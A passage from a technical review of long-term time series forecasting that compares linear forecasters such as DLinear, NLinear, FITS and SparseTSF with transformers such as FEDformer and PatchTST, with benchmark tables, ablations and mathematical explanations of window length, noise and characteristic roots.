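In the final version of the paper, NLinear had a lower MSE than every transformer in all 36 combinations of dataset and horizon. Zeng and colleagues describe the gains as 20 to 50 per cent in most cases, and the best linear model's gain over the best transformer was in that range in 21 of the 36. On ETTh1 the gain ranged from under 1 to 13 per cent.

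However, the linear models were given longer input windows by default (L = 336) than the transformers (L = 96), according to an appendix to the paper by Zeng and colleagues. The paper's first version, from May 2022, used 96 steps for every model (36 on ILI), and its results were much closer. The table gives the MSE for every dataset except ILI, averaged over the four horizons.

| | DLinear, L = 96 | FEDformer, L = 96 | DLinear, L = 336 |
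|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.209 | 0.214 | 0.166 |
| Traffic | 0.625 | 0.610 | 0.434 |
| Weather | 0.265 | 0.309 | 0.246 |
| Exchange | 0.267 | 0.519 | 0.297 |
| ETTh1 | 0.456 | 0.440 | 0.423 |
| ETTh2 | 0.457 | 0.434 | 0.431 |
| ETTm1 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.357 |
| ETTm2 | 0.299 | 0.305 | 0.267 |

With equal windows, DLinear had the lower MSE in 25 of the 36 combinations and FEDformer in the other 11, including all four horizons on ETTh1. On Electricity and Traffic, the longer window accounts for nearly all of DLinear's advantage, probably because of the weekly cycle. A 96-hour window covers four days, so a linear model forecasting a Monday has data only from the preceding Thursday to Sunday. A 336-hour window covers two full weeks and so includes earlier Mondays.

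Results collected in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) fit this explanation. SparseTSF, a linear model with very few weights, had an average MSE on Traffic of 0.635 with a 96-step window and 0.467 with a 192-step window, the first listed that covers a week. Extending the window to 720 steps lowered the MSE only to 0.405.

Zeng and colleagues defend the unequal windows by arguing that each type of model got the length that suited it, because linear models underfit on short windows and transformers overfit on long ones. They varied the window length L from 24 to 720 on the hourly datasets and found that the transformers' errors stayed level or rose as the window grew. The linear models' errors fell on most datasets, though not on Exchange. For someone choosing between the published models, this is a reasonable defence. But the transformers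 ran with their default settings, so a transformer tuned for long windows might still benefit from them.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how much the transformers used the most recent data. FEDformer and Autoformer forecast the same 720 steps twice, once from the 96 steps just before them and once from the 96 steps before those. On Electricity, FEDformer's MSE rose only from 0.251 to 0.265, and Autoformer's from 0.255 to 0.287. The changes on Traffic were smaller. They conclude that the models pick up little beyond trend and periodicity. But the design makes such small changes likely, because 96 hourly steps span exactly four days, so both windows start at the same point in the daily cycle. The experiment also didn't include a linear model for comparison.

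None of this tests the original suspicion that direct forecasting produced the transformers' earlier gains. Testing it would require iterated versions of the linear model or the transformers. The linear results show only that direct forecasting can do well without attention. Informer's comparison of decoders partly supports the suspicion, since one-pass output helped at T = 480 but not at T = 336. Zeng and colleagues presented this explanation as a conclusion in the abstract of their first version, but kept it only as a hypothesis in the final version.

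### Reducing Informer to a linear layer

To find out which parts of a transformer help, Zeng and colleagues simplified Informer in three steps, with L = 96 throughout. They first replaced each attention layer with a linear layer, whose weights don't depend on the input. Then they removed everything except the embedding and linear layers, and finally kept only a single linear layer.

| MSE | Informer | Attention replaced | Embedding and linear layers | Linear |
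|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, T = 96 | 0.847 | 1.003 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| Exchange, T = 720 | 2.478 | 2.102 | 2.026 | 0.763 |
| ETTh1, T = 96 | 0.865 | 0.613 | 0.454 | 0.400 |
| ETTh1, T = 720 | 1.181 | 0.902 | 1.051 | 0.515 |

Replacing Informer's attention lowered the error in seven of the eight settings tested on these two small datasets, all except Exchange at T = 96. The experiment is weaker evidence about Autoformer and FEDformer, which use different mechanisms and already had much lower errors.

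The last step changes both the number of layers and whether the model combines variables. The first three models combine them because Informer's embedding merges all variables at a time step into one vector, while Linear forecasts each variable from its own history. Part of the final improvement may come from treating the variables separately.

### What shuffling the input shows

Attention by itself ignores the order of its tokens, and Zeng and colleagues argue that positional encodings can't fully make up for this. To test the claim, they shuffled the time steps in the input window, or swapped its two halves, and measured how much the forecasts deteriorated. If a model's error doesn't change, it was not using the order. The results for T = 96 are:

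| MSE | Original order | Shuffled | Halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1: Linear | 0.395 | 0.824 | 0.431 |
| ETTh1: FEDformer | 0.376 | 0.753 | 0.405 |
| ETTh1: Autoformer | 0.455 | 0.838 | 0.458 |
| ETTh1: Informer | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Exchange: Linear | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.169 |
| Exchange: FEDformer | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Exchange: Autoformer | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Exchange: Informer | 0.952 | 1.004 | 0.959 |

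The ETTh1 results contradict the general claim. Averaged over the four horizons, shuffling the input raised FEDformer's error by 73 per cent, Autoformer's by 57 and Linear's by 81. Shuffling could not raise a model's error that much if the model had already lost the order of its input. FEDformer was also more accurate than Linear on unshuffled input, with MSEs from 0.376 to 0.468 across the horizons, compared with 0.395 to 0.520 for Linear.

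The claim is better supported for attention over single time steps. Of the three transformers, only Informer uses this kind of attention, and shuffling barely changed its results on either dataset. (The paper's table swaps Informer's average changes between the two datasets. The correct figures are about 2 per cent on Exchange and close to zero on ETTh1.) Autoformer shifts whole series and FEDformer filters frequencies, so both depend on order by design.

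Even Informer is sensitive to input order on some datasets. When Zeng and colleagues removed its positional encoding on Traffic, its MSE at T = 96 rose from 0.719 to 1.035. FEDformer and Autoformer did slightly better without positional encoding at that horizon, but Autoformer relied heavily on time stamps. At T = 720, removing them raised its MSE from 0.638 to 0.769, and removing positional encoding as well raised it to 1.300.

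The Exchange results reflect both the data and the models. The most useful number in a window of exchange rates is the latest one, and shuffling hides which one that is. Shuffling raised Linear's error by two thirds at T = 96, so the order does carry information at that horizon. FEDformer failed to use it, and its error with the order intact (0.161) was higher than Linear's on shuffled input (0.133). At T = 720, however, shuffling raised even Linear's error by less than 2 per cent, from 0.806 to 0.819. The order holds little that a linear model can use at that horizon, so an unchanged score there is hardly any evidence that a transformer ignores order.

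Swapping the two halves of the input window supports this reading. If the window is 96 steps long, as Linear's scores suggest, each half covers exactly two days of ETTh1's hourly data, so the swap leaves every value at its correct hour of the day. The swap raised Linear's average error by only 5 per cent on ETTh1, but by 47 per cent on Exchange, where it moves the latest value to the middle of the window.

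### Training data and naive forecasts

Transformers usually need a lot of data, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether the benchmarks were too small for them. When they cut the Traffic training set from about 12,300 hours to 8,760 (one full year), FEDformer's error fell by about 3 per cent at each horizon, and Autoformer's fell at three of the four. They conclude that the amount of training data isn't the limiting factor.

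The evidence for this is weak. In the first version's table, DLinear's error also fell by about 3 per cent, which suggests that the discarded months were less like the test period than the months that were kept. Removing 29 per cent of one dataset also can't show what ten or a hundred times as much data would do.

On Exchange, no transformer matched a forecast that repeats the last value, which is some of the strongest evidence against transformers. It is much weaker evidence for linear models, since repeating the last value also beat Linear and NLinear at T = 720. Ait Yahia and colleagues later fitted a linear model with L = 720 by regularised least squares instead of gradual training. It also lost to the last value, with errors of 0.084 against 0.081 at T = 96 and 0.916 against 0.810 at T = 720. The test period is only about 1,500 days, so it contains just two non-overlapping 720-day horizons,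 and chance could easily decide the ranking.

Several of the transformers were easy for linear models to beat, since on some benchmarks they did worse than a forecast that repeats the last day. Ait Yahia and colleagues added this baseline, which suits data with daily cycles and was missing from the original study. Its MSE on ETTh1 at T = 96 is 0.512. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, FEDformer (0.376) and Autoformer (0.449) had lower errors than this, but Pyraformer (0.664), Informer (0.865) and LogTrans (0.878) had higher ones. On ETTm1 at the same horizon, Autoformer (0.505) also did worse than the baseline (0.423).

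### Two replies

Han and colleagues offered a different explanation for the linear models' success. The linear models were variable-independent and the transformers cross-variable, so the study had changed two things at once. They trained seven kinds of model both ways with L = 96 and found that variable-independent training reduced MSE by about 40 per cent on average for Informer and 39 per cent for a plain transformer, against 26 per cent for Linear. These are some of their MSEs at T = 96:

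| | Linear, cross-variable | Linear, variable-independent | Transformer, cross-variable | Transformer, variable-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.444 | 0.196 | 0.257 | 0.163 |
| Traffic | Out of memory | 0.651 | 0.650 | 0.526 |
| ETTh1 | 0.514 | 0.386 | 0.966 | 0.533 |
| Exchange | 0.274 | 0.088 | 0.659 | 0.137 |
| Weather | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.423 | 0.225 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the linear model's advantage came mainly from the training strategy, and this largely explains the size of the gap. Variable-independent training closes about three quarters of the gap between the cross-variable transformer and the variable-independent linear model on ETTh1, and about nine tenths on Exchange. On Electricity and Traffic, the two datasets with the most series, it puts the transformer ahead of the linear model.

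But Linear had the lower error on the other seven datasets when both models were variable-independent. It also won most of the single-series tests by Zeng and colleagues, where there are no other variables to mix in. On the four ETT datasets, NLinear beat every transformer in 12 of 16 settings and tied in one, although the default windows were again unequal. Han and colleagues tested horizons only up to 96 steps, so their results don't show what happens at 720.

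Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library of transformer models, published a more direct rebuttal in 2023. The Chinese edition of the post is titled *Transformer 模型能够有效地进行时间序列预测 (使用 Autoformer)* ("Transformer models can forecast time series effectively (with Autoformer)"). It compares models by mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecast's mean absolute error by the error of repeating the previous season's values in the training data. A variable-independent Autoformer had a lower error than DLinear on Traffic (0.910 against 0.965), Electricity (0.751 against 0.831) and Exchange (1.087 against 1.690).

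The worked example in this reply, on Traffic, shows the value of extra inputs but can't separate it from the value of attention. The horizon is 24 hours, and DLinear gets only the last 48 hours of data. The transformers also get calendar covariates and earlier values, inputs that they accept easily and DLinear doesn't. As the post explains, 48 hours is too short a window for DLinear to distinguish weekdays from weekends, and a longer one would fix this. The post's other Traffic results are consistent with those of Han and colleagues. A plain transformer scored 0.876 when variable-independent but 1.046, worse than DLinear, when cross-variable.

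### How far the result extends

Later work has repeated the result for the early transformers on other data. In *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), the task was to forecast temperature from other measurements alone. Informer and Autoformer did worse than all three linear models. The plain transformer had a test MSE of 1.437, compared with 0.522 for NLinear, even though its training error was only 0.033. A gap that wide between training and test error means the transformer overfitted, as Zeng and colleagues had suspected of the models in their study.

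They narrowed their broader claim between versions. In May 2022 they called the abilities of transformers exaggerated "at least for the time series forecasting problem", which became "at least for the existing LTSF [long-term time series forecasting] benchmarks" in the final version. Even the narrower wording covers transformers in general, but they tested five early designs. They also used changes in forecast error to infer what those models had learned. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) objects that both sides of the debate have relied on benchmark scores without examining what transformers learn internally.

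The result does not hold for PatchTST, a later transformer that applies attention to patches. *FreqLite* (2026), which proposes a new linear-scale model, reports that a small PatchTST had the lowest average MSE with 96-step windows, at 0.354 against 0.362 for NLinear and 0.399 for DLinear. With longer windows, the new model had lower error than PatchTST.

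## What can a linear forecaster represent, and where does it fail?

One-layer linear models do well on the standard benchmarks because most of those series consist of cycles and slow trends, and a weighted sum of past values can continue both. When there is no noise, very few past values are enough to continue them exactly, so noise is the main reason to use a longer window. A linear model cannot change its weights in response to what the window contains.

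### Continuing a wave from two values

Take a wave with a period of p steps, x_t = A·cos(ωt + φ), where ω = 2π/p. The identity cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2·cos a·cos b, with a = ωt + φ and b = ω, gives x_(t+1) + x_(t−1) = 2cos(ω)·x_t, and so

x_(t+1) = 2cos(2π/p)·x_t − x_(t−1)

With a period of 6 steps the first weight is 1, so each value is the last one minus the one before it: 1, 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, 2. The height A and the starting point φ have dropped out of the rule. The same two weights therefore continue every wave of that period, in a factory's electricity use or a small flat's. A direct forecaster needs a different pair of weights for each future step h, but still only two:

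x_(t+h) = [sin((h+1)ω)·x_t − sin(hω)·x_(t−1)] / sin ω

Substituting x_t = r^t into the first rule gives r² − 2cos(ω)·r + 1 = 0, whose solutions, e^(iω) and e^(−iω), are the characteristic roots of the wave. Multiplying the quadratics of K waves gives a polynomial of degree 2K, which corresponds to a rule for their sum that uses 2K past values. The review *Hankel low-rank approximation and completion in time series analysis and forecasting* (2022) gives the general theorem. Each wave needs two lags because the non-real roots of a real series come in pairs. A constant level adds a root equal to 1, and a straight-line trend needs that root twice.

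A daily cycle of any shape in hourly data has at most 24 roots: one for the level, two for each of 11 waves, and one for a wave that alternates every hour. So a window of 24 steps is enough to forecast it, and the simplest rule repeats the value from 24 hours earlier.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting*, use these roots to show that a given set of weights can forecast any series whose roots are among the model's own. In their example, weights fitted to 0.01t² + sin t also forecast the unseen series t + cos t, because its roots are a subset of those of the original series. The same weights fail on cos 1.1t. A model that continues it as a wave of frequency 1 would be half a cycle off after about 31 steps.

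This matters when all series share one set of weights. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023), which introduced the model RLinear, reports that linear maps capture periodic patterns well but do poorly on non-periodic signals and on series with different periods. Wang and colleagues show that shared weights can handle different periods if the window has at least as many lags as the series have distinct roots between them. For example, a 24-hour cycle and a 25-hour cycle of any shape share only the root 1, so together they have 48 distinct roots and a shared model would need 48 lags.

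### Noise and longer windows

The two-value rule forecasts real data poorly because it amplifies noise. Suppose each hourly reading is a 24-hour wave plus independent noise with variance 1, and we want to forecast six hours ahead. The formula above puts weights of 3.73 and −3.86 on the last two readings. These weights nearly cancel for the wave, but they multiply the noise variance by the sum of their squares. The table compares four rules, all of which are exact without noise. The error variance includes 1 for the noise in the future reading, which no model can forecast.

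| Forecast for six hours ahead | Window needed | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two-value rule | 2 | 29.9 |
| Same hour on the previous day | 19 | 2.0 |
| Average of the same hour on the last four days | 91 | 1.25 |
| Sum of 96 readings with cosine-shaped weights | 96 | 1.02 |

The last rule works only for a pure wave, while the four-day average works for any daily shape. The extra error is the number of roots divided by the number of time steps covered, or 2/96 for the wave and 24/96 for the general shape. Averaging over 14 days instead of four would reduce the error from 1.25 to 1.07, so a longer window helps even if the distant past contains no information that the recent past lacks.

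The cost is that a model with a longer window has more weights to learn. Wang and colleagues prove that when a linear model is trained on pure noise, its weights approach their correct value of zero only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the length of the training series. Halving the error in the weights takes four times the data. In ordinary regression, the extra error from estimating L weights on N independent examples is roughly L/N times the error variance. Adding this to the cost of noise in the input gives a rough estimate for a daily cycle:

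error variance ≈ 1 + 24/L + L/N

With N = 8,640, about the number of hours in ETTh1's training period, the estimate is 1.26 for L = 96, 1.11 for L = 336 and 1.12 for L = 720. Sharing the weights across many series increases N and so favours longer windows.

A window of 720 steps gives the model far more roots than the signal has. *On signal and extraneous roots in Singular Spectrum Analysis* (2010) describes the noise-free case, in which the extra roots are harmless because a series that obeys a short rule also obeys every longer rule whose polynomial has the short rule's polynomial as a factor. When the series is noisy, training fits the extra roots to the noise.

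### DLinear, NLinear, RLinear and FITS are nearly the same model

Several linear forecasters appeared after 2022, each with its own architecture. In *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, Toner and Darlow prove that these architectures barely change what the models can represent.

DLinear is the simplest case. Its moving average is itself a weighted sum, so the trend can be written as D·x for a fixed table D. If B and C are the weights for the remainder and the trend, the forecast is

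B(x − Dx) + C·Dx = (B − BD + CD)·x

DLinear splits the input x into a moving average and a remainder, multiplies them by separate weight matrices B and C, and adds the results. Because the moving average is linear in x, the forecast is still a single matrix multiplied by x, so Linear can reproduce it. DLinear can also reproduce any Linear forecast A·x by setting B = C = A. The two models can therefore produce exactly the same forecasts, although DLinear has twice as many weights.

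In NLinear, subtracting the last value and adding it back makes each row of weights sum to 1, so if every value in the window rises by 10, every forecast also rises by 10. A rule whose weights sum to 1 always has the characteristic root 1, so Wang and colleagues describe instance normalisation as adding that root to the model. RLinear, a linear layer with RevIN, also has rows that sum to 1, and it multiplies its constant term b by the window's standard deviation σ(x).

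FITS first converts the window into frequencies, applies a linear layer to them and converts the result back. All three steps are linear. Toner and Darlow prove that FITS can represent every linear forecast if it keeps all frequencies and L is at least T − 2. The models fall into three groups:

| Form of the forecast | Models | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A·x + b | Linear, DLinear, FITS | None |
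| A·x + b | NLinear | Rows of A sum to 1 |
| A·x + b·σ(x) | RLinear, FITS with instance normalisation | Rows of A sum to 1 |

Minimising the squared error of a linear model is a convex problem, which means that there are no local minima to get stuck in. The solution can also be computed directly. If the rows of X are the training windows and the rows of Y the values that followed them, the best weights without a constant term are

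Wᵀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Toner and Darlow compared this closed-form solution with models trained in the usual way, by gradient descent. After 50 passes through the ETTh1 training data, the trained models had nearly identical weights to each other and to the closed-form solution. The closed-form solution forecast better in 23 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon (72 per cent). These are some of their MSEs at T = 720:

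| | Closed form | Linear, trained | Closed form, normalised | RLinear, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| ETTh2 | 0.900 | 0.619 | 0.380 | 0.384 |
| Electricity | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Exchange | 1.392 | 0.717 | 0.992 | 0.948 |

On Electricity, Traffic and Weather, all nine versions in the study were within 0.008 of each other at every horizon, so most of the wins behind the 72 per cent are very small. Toner and Darlow suggest that a linear model may lack the capacity to do better on these larger datasets. Instance normalisation matters much more than the choice between the architectures. It more than halves the closed-form error on ETTh2 but slightly increases it on Electricity.

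On Exchange, a trained model beat the closed-form solution at all four horizons. One likely reason is that gradient descent with early stopping leaves the weights short of the exact minimum, which limits overfitting. FITS seems to benefit from a similar side effect of training. With normalisation it scored 0.428 on ETTh1 at T = 720, better than the closed form's 0.460, although the two can represent the same forecasts. Toner and Darlow attribute this to the scaling of FITS's Fourier transform, which makes the constant term update very slowly during training and so keeps it small.

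### Doing the same with fewer weights

With L = T = 720, a plain linear layer has 518,400 weights. FITS, SparseTSF and CycleNet reduce this number by building in assumptions about the data.

FITS treats fast fluctuations as mostly noise. It normalises the window, computes the Fourier transform, discards all frequencies above a cutoff, and applies a linear layer whose complex weights can change both the strength and the timing of each wave. The inverse transform then returns L + T values, and the last T are the forecast. In a 720-hour window, the daily cycle has frequency index 30. Keeping waves with periods of eight hours or longer retains indices 0 to 90, which takes 91 × 182 = 16,562 complex weights.

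Eefsen, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series*, reproduced the results of FITS and found that it excels on periodic data but struggles with series that trend, have no cycle or look random. The trouble with trends probably comes from its low-pass filter. A Fourier transform treats the window as if it repeated, so a rising series appears to drop suddenly at the end of each repetition, and representing that drop takes high frequencies. Toner and Darlow found in early experiments that the filter made forecasts worse. Eefsen and colleagues got better results by combining FITS with DLinear.

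*SparseTSF* (2024) assumes that each hour of the day depends mainly on the same hour of earlier days. It splits a 720-hour window into 24 series of 30 daily values, one for each hour, and uses the same 30 × 30 table of weights to forecast all of them. Before the split, a smoothing filter with 25 weights lets neighbouring hours have some influence, which brings the total to 925 weights. The linear solution to the toy example with two customers has the same structure. Both of its rows contain the weights −1 and 2, one step apart, so two weights could replace all eight. The paper lists very long periods and multiple periods as unsolved problems.

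*CycleNet* (2024) stores each series' cycle in the model as a table of learned values, such as 168 values for a weekly cycle in hourly data, instead of reading the cycle from the window. It subtracts the matching part of the cycle from the window, forecasts the remainder with a linear layer or a two-layer MLP, and adds the next part of the cycle back. The model can therefore forecast a Monday from a 96-hour window that runs from Thursday to Sunday. For the 321 customers in Electricity, the cycles take 53,928 parameters. With L = 96 and T = 720, the linear layer adds 69,120, for a total of 123,048, about half as many as a linear layer with a 336-hour window.

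The linear version of CycleNet falls outside Toner and Darlow's three groups because its constant term depends on the hour of the week. It requires each window's starting position in the cycle as an input, and the user must choose the cycle length in advance.

### How far regularisation and tuning go

Restricting the weights in this way requires a correct guess about the period or the cutoff. Wang and colleagues instead try to remove the noise-fitting part of the weights without specifying a period. Their first method, reduced-rank regression, computes the closed-form solution and then keeps only the few patterns that account for most of the variation in its forecasts. The second, Root Purge, adds a penalty during training:

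loss = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + λ·‖f(Y − Ŷ)‖²

Here f is the linear model and Y − Ŷ is the forecast error, cropped or padded to the length of the window. If the error is pure noise, a good model should forecast zero from it, so any nonzero output raises the loss.

With L = 720, one of these two methods had the lowest MSE in 22 of 24 settings on the four ETT datasets, Weather and Exchange. PatchTST, a transformer, was best in the other two. The comparison favours the new methods, since Wang and colleagues used test errors to choose λ and to make the final choice of rank. The plain linear model in their own follow-up test also shows how little of the lead comes from regularisation:

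| MSE, T = 96 | Plain linear | With Root Purge | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, shared weights | 0.375 | 0.359 | 0.385 |
| ETTh1, separate weights per series | 0.397 | 0.357 | – |
| ETTh2, shared weights | 0.270 | 0.269 | 0.274 |
| ETTm1, shared weights | 0.306 | 0.305 | 0.292 |
| ETTm1, separate weights per series | 0.297 | 0.292 | – |

Root Purge helps most on ETTh1 with separate weights, where each set of weights has only a year of hourly data to learn from. The L/N estimate would predict this. On ETTm1, which has four times as many readings per series, separate weights already do better than shared ones at this horizon.

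Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, tune the inputs as well as the weights. Their method, SearchCast, uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the closed-form solution:

Wᵀ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

A search over the window length, normalisation, penalty strength λ and training-data augmentation produces models that beat transformer, MLP and convolutional baselines on six of eight benchmarks, and beat earlier linear models in most settings.

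The search also shows that a longer horizon doesn't always need a longer window. Huang and colleagues fitted a power law relating the best window length L to the horizon T, with exponents from +0.46 on ETTm2 to −0.19 on Exchange and Traffic. When the horizon grows from 96 to 720 steps, the best window becomes about 2.5 times as long on ETTm2, but about a third shorter on Exchange and Traffic. Normalising by the most recent part of the window almost always worked better than normalising by all of it. This is a compromise between NLinear, which uses only the last value, and RLinear, which uses the whole window. The best degree of weight sharing ranged from one set of weights for all series to a separate set for each.

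SearchCast's gain over ordinary regression appears to be small. Its headline MSEs include 0.369 on ETTh1, 0.130 on Electricity, 0.379 on Traffic and 0.081 on Exchange. These look like results for T = 96, where the better of Toner and Darlow's two closed-form solutions scored 0.375, 0.133, 0.385 and 0.086. If so, SearchCast does no better on Exchange than repeating the last value, which also scores 0.081. The results still strongly support including a well-tuned linear model in any comparison, but they can't establish that linear models are better than the other families unless the baselines were tuned with a similar search.

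### One set of weights for every situation

For some data, a linear model is the best possible choice. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) studies series in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. It proves that transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention can't have a lower expected MSE than classical linear prediction on these series, and that they do strictly worse with a finite window. The proof doesn't cover ordinary softmax attention or data that follow more than one rule.

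Two rules are enough to defeat a linear model. Suppose that half of the series follow x_(t+1) = 0.9·x_t + noise, so that high values tend to stay high, and the other half follow x_(t+1) = −0.9·x_t + noise, so that high values tend to be followed by low ones. The noise again has a variance of 1. With only the last value to go on, the best shared weight is 0, the average of 0.9 and −0.9. With two values, the best rule is

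x̂_(t+1) = 0.81·x_(t−1)

This works for both groups because 0.9² and (−0.9)² are equal, but it ignores the most recent value, and its error variance is 1.81. A longer window doesn't help a linear model, because the best linear weights depend only on the average correlations between time steps, and earlier values add nothing once x_(t−1) is in the model. A person could tell the two kinds of series apart by checking whether neighbouring values usually have the same sign, and a nonlinear model can do the same and bring the error variance close to 1.

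Giving each series its own weights would solve the problem in this example, but not if a single series switched between the two rules every few weeks. A linear model can handle a change in behaviour that follows the calendar, such as the weekend, because the change is part of a weekly cycle, but it can't handle one that can be detected only from recent data. After a factory shuts down unexpectedly, for instance, the model applies the same weights to the flat line as to a normal week.

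The need to tell series apart is another explanation for the benefit of long windows. In *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) divide forecasting into identifying the process that generated the window and predicting its next value. If the process depends only on its last P values, a model trained on that one series needs only those P values. Butera and colleagues prove that a model shared across series needs more than P values to reach the minimum error, provided the last P values don't already identify the process. They trained small recurrent networks on 1,000 series generated from different nonlinear processes with P = 2. Networks trained on a single series came close to the minimum error with a window of 2, but the shared network needed a much longer window.

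Butera and colleagues then tested two pretrained forecasters, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, on traffic, energy and climate data. The models received the last 24 time steps and an older stretch of the same series that ended two weeks earlier. On most datasets, lengthening the older stretch reduced the error about as much as lengthening the recent window did. The researchers conclude that the models use part of the window to identify the process that generated the series. However, the older stretch also shows the daily and weekly cycles, so the test doesn't fully separate this identification from ordinary use of seasonal patterns.

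Their explanation applies mainly to nonlinear models. As the example with 0.9 and −0.9 shows, a linear model can't adapt its weights to the process that generated the window. A long window helps a linear model by averaging out noise, covering longer cycles and accommodating the roots of more series.

Some recent models choose between several linear layers. *GatedLinear* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) routes the input among several linear components, on the grounds that smooth trends, drifting levels and strict repetition call for different and often incompatible rules. *Super-Linear* uses the frequencies in the window to select from linear models that specialise in different frequencies. *CATS-Linear* (2025) combines a classifier with an improved DLinear. Although each component is linear, the model as a whole is not, because its weights depend on the input.

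A model's name isn't a reliable guide either. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026) call *vLinear* linear-based, but it contains two-layer MLPs and layer normalisation, which are both nonlinear. It also combines information across variables, unlike the linear models in this section. Its mixing step computes one weighted average of the features of all C series and passes that average to every series. For Electricity this takes 321 learned weights, while attention across the series would compare 103,041 pairs.

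vLinear has an average MSE of 0.153 on Electricity over the four horizons, compared with 0.212 for DLinear. That gap is weak evidence for the value of vLinear's nonlinear parts, because DLinear's score is typical of a 96-step window. The closed-form linear regression in Toner and Darlow's tests uses a longer window and averages 0.160.

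## What do patching and attention across variables change?

Transformers from late 2022 onwards mostly keep ordinary attention but change the token, which was previously a single time step. In PatchTST, a token is a patch of one series, and in iTransformer it is a whole series. Crossformer and TimeXer use attention both within and between series. These choices also determine whether one series' past can influence another's forecast.

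### PatchTST: attention between patches

Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, introduced PatchTST, a variable-independent transformer with global parameters. It has six steps:

1. Apply instance normalisation to the window.
2. Append S copies of the last value, then cut the window into patches of P steps, each starting S steps after the one before.
3. Multiply each patch by a learned table that turns its P values into a vector of D numbers, and add a learned vector for the patch's position.
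4. Pass these tokens through three layers of ordinary attention and small MLPs.
5. Flatten the output, which means joining the N token vectors end to end.
6. Use one linear layer to project this long vector to the T forecast values, then reverse the normalisation.

The number of patches is

N = ⌊(L − P)/S⌋ + 2

With L = 336, P = 16 and S = 8, each series becomes 320/8 + 2 = 42 tokens. A window of 512 steps gives 64 tokens, the "64 words" of the paper's title. For each series, an attention head compares 42² = 1,764 pairs of patches, whereas time-step tokens would require 336² = 112,896 pairs, 64 times as many. Training on Traffic ran about 22 times as fast with patches.

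Nie and colleagues argue that a single time step lacks the meaning that a word has in a sentence. In Customer A's normalised window from the toy example (−1.16, 0.39, −0.39, 1.16), the value 0.39 alone doesn't show whether use is rising or falling. With P = S = 2, the first two patches are (−1.16, 0.39) and (−0.39, 1.16). Each rises by 1.55, so attention can match them.

The forecast still comes from a large linear layer. With D = 128, flattening 42 tokens gives 5,376 numbers. At T = 720, this layer has 3.9 million weights, 16 times as many as a linear model that reads the 336 steps directly.

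### Separating patching from variable independence

PatchTST differs from the early transformers in both its tokens and its treatment of variables, so Nie and colleagues removed each change in turn. These are the MSEs for L = 336 and T = 96:

| | Both | Independence only | Patching only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.196 | 0.205 |
| Traffic | 0.367 | 0.397 | 0.595 | Out of memory |
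| Weather | 0.152 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.177 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.365 | 0.416 | 0.455 |
| ETTm1 | 0.290 | 0.300 | 0.326 | 0.324 |

Variable independence matters more than patching on all five datasets. On Electricity, removing variable independence raises the MSE by 0.066, while removing patching raises it by only 0.006. Part of that 0.006 may come from the patched models' longer training, because the unpatched models made at most 20 passes through the Electricity and Traffic data instead of the usual 100. Patching makes a large difference only on ILI, where it lowers the average MSE from 2.088 to 1.539.

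The "patching only" model combines series crudely, however. It merges the simultaneous patches of all series into one token, so on Electricity it compresses 321 × 16 = 5,136 values into a vector of 128 numbers. The experiment shows that this kind of mixing does harm, but it doesn't test attention between separate series.

Patching helps mainly by making long windows computationally practical. On Traffic at T = 96, a variable-independent transformer with time-step tokens had an MSE of 0.518 with a 96-step window and 0.397 with a 336-step window. Patching then lowered it to 0.367, so the longer window accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. Using every fourth value from a 380-step window, which also makes 96 tokens, gave an MSE of 0.447, so older data helped even at a quarter of the resolution.

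PatchTST keeps improving over a range of windows where the early transformers did not:

| MSE | L = 96 | L = 192 | L = 336 | L = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, T = 96 | 0.477 | 0.401 | 0.367 | 0.365 |
| Electricity, T = 96 | 0.174 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Weather, T = 96 | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| ETTh2, T = 336 | 0.381 | 0.350 | 0.331 | 0.375 |

Beyond a window of 336 steps, the improvement is small or absent on several datasets, and on ETTh2 the error rises at all four horizons, although Nie and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The large drop in error on Traffic between 96 and 192 steps resembles the pattern in the linear models, which also improve when the window first covers a full week.

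### How much better than DLinear?

In the original 2022 results, PatchTST had a lower MSE than DLinear in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon when both used the same window length. PatchTST normalises each window, which DLinear does not do, so Nie and colleagues also ran PatchTST without this step, which allows a more even comparison. The table shows the MSE averaged over four horizons, with L = 336 (104 for ILI).

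| | DLinear | PatchTST | PatchTST without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.163 |
| Traffic | 0.434 | 0.396 | 0.452 |
| Weather | 0.246 | 0.230 | 0.229 |
| ETTh1 | 0.423 | 0.417 | 0.442 |
| ETTh2 | 0.431 | 0.331 | 0.463 |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.352 | 0.371 |
| ETTm2 | 0.267 | 0.258 | 0.272 |
| ILI | 2.169 | 1.539 | 4.260 |

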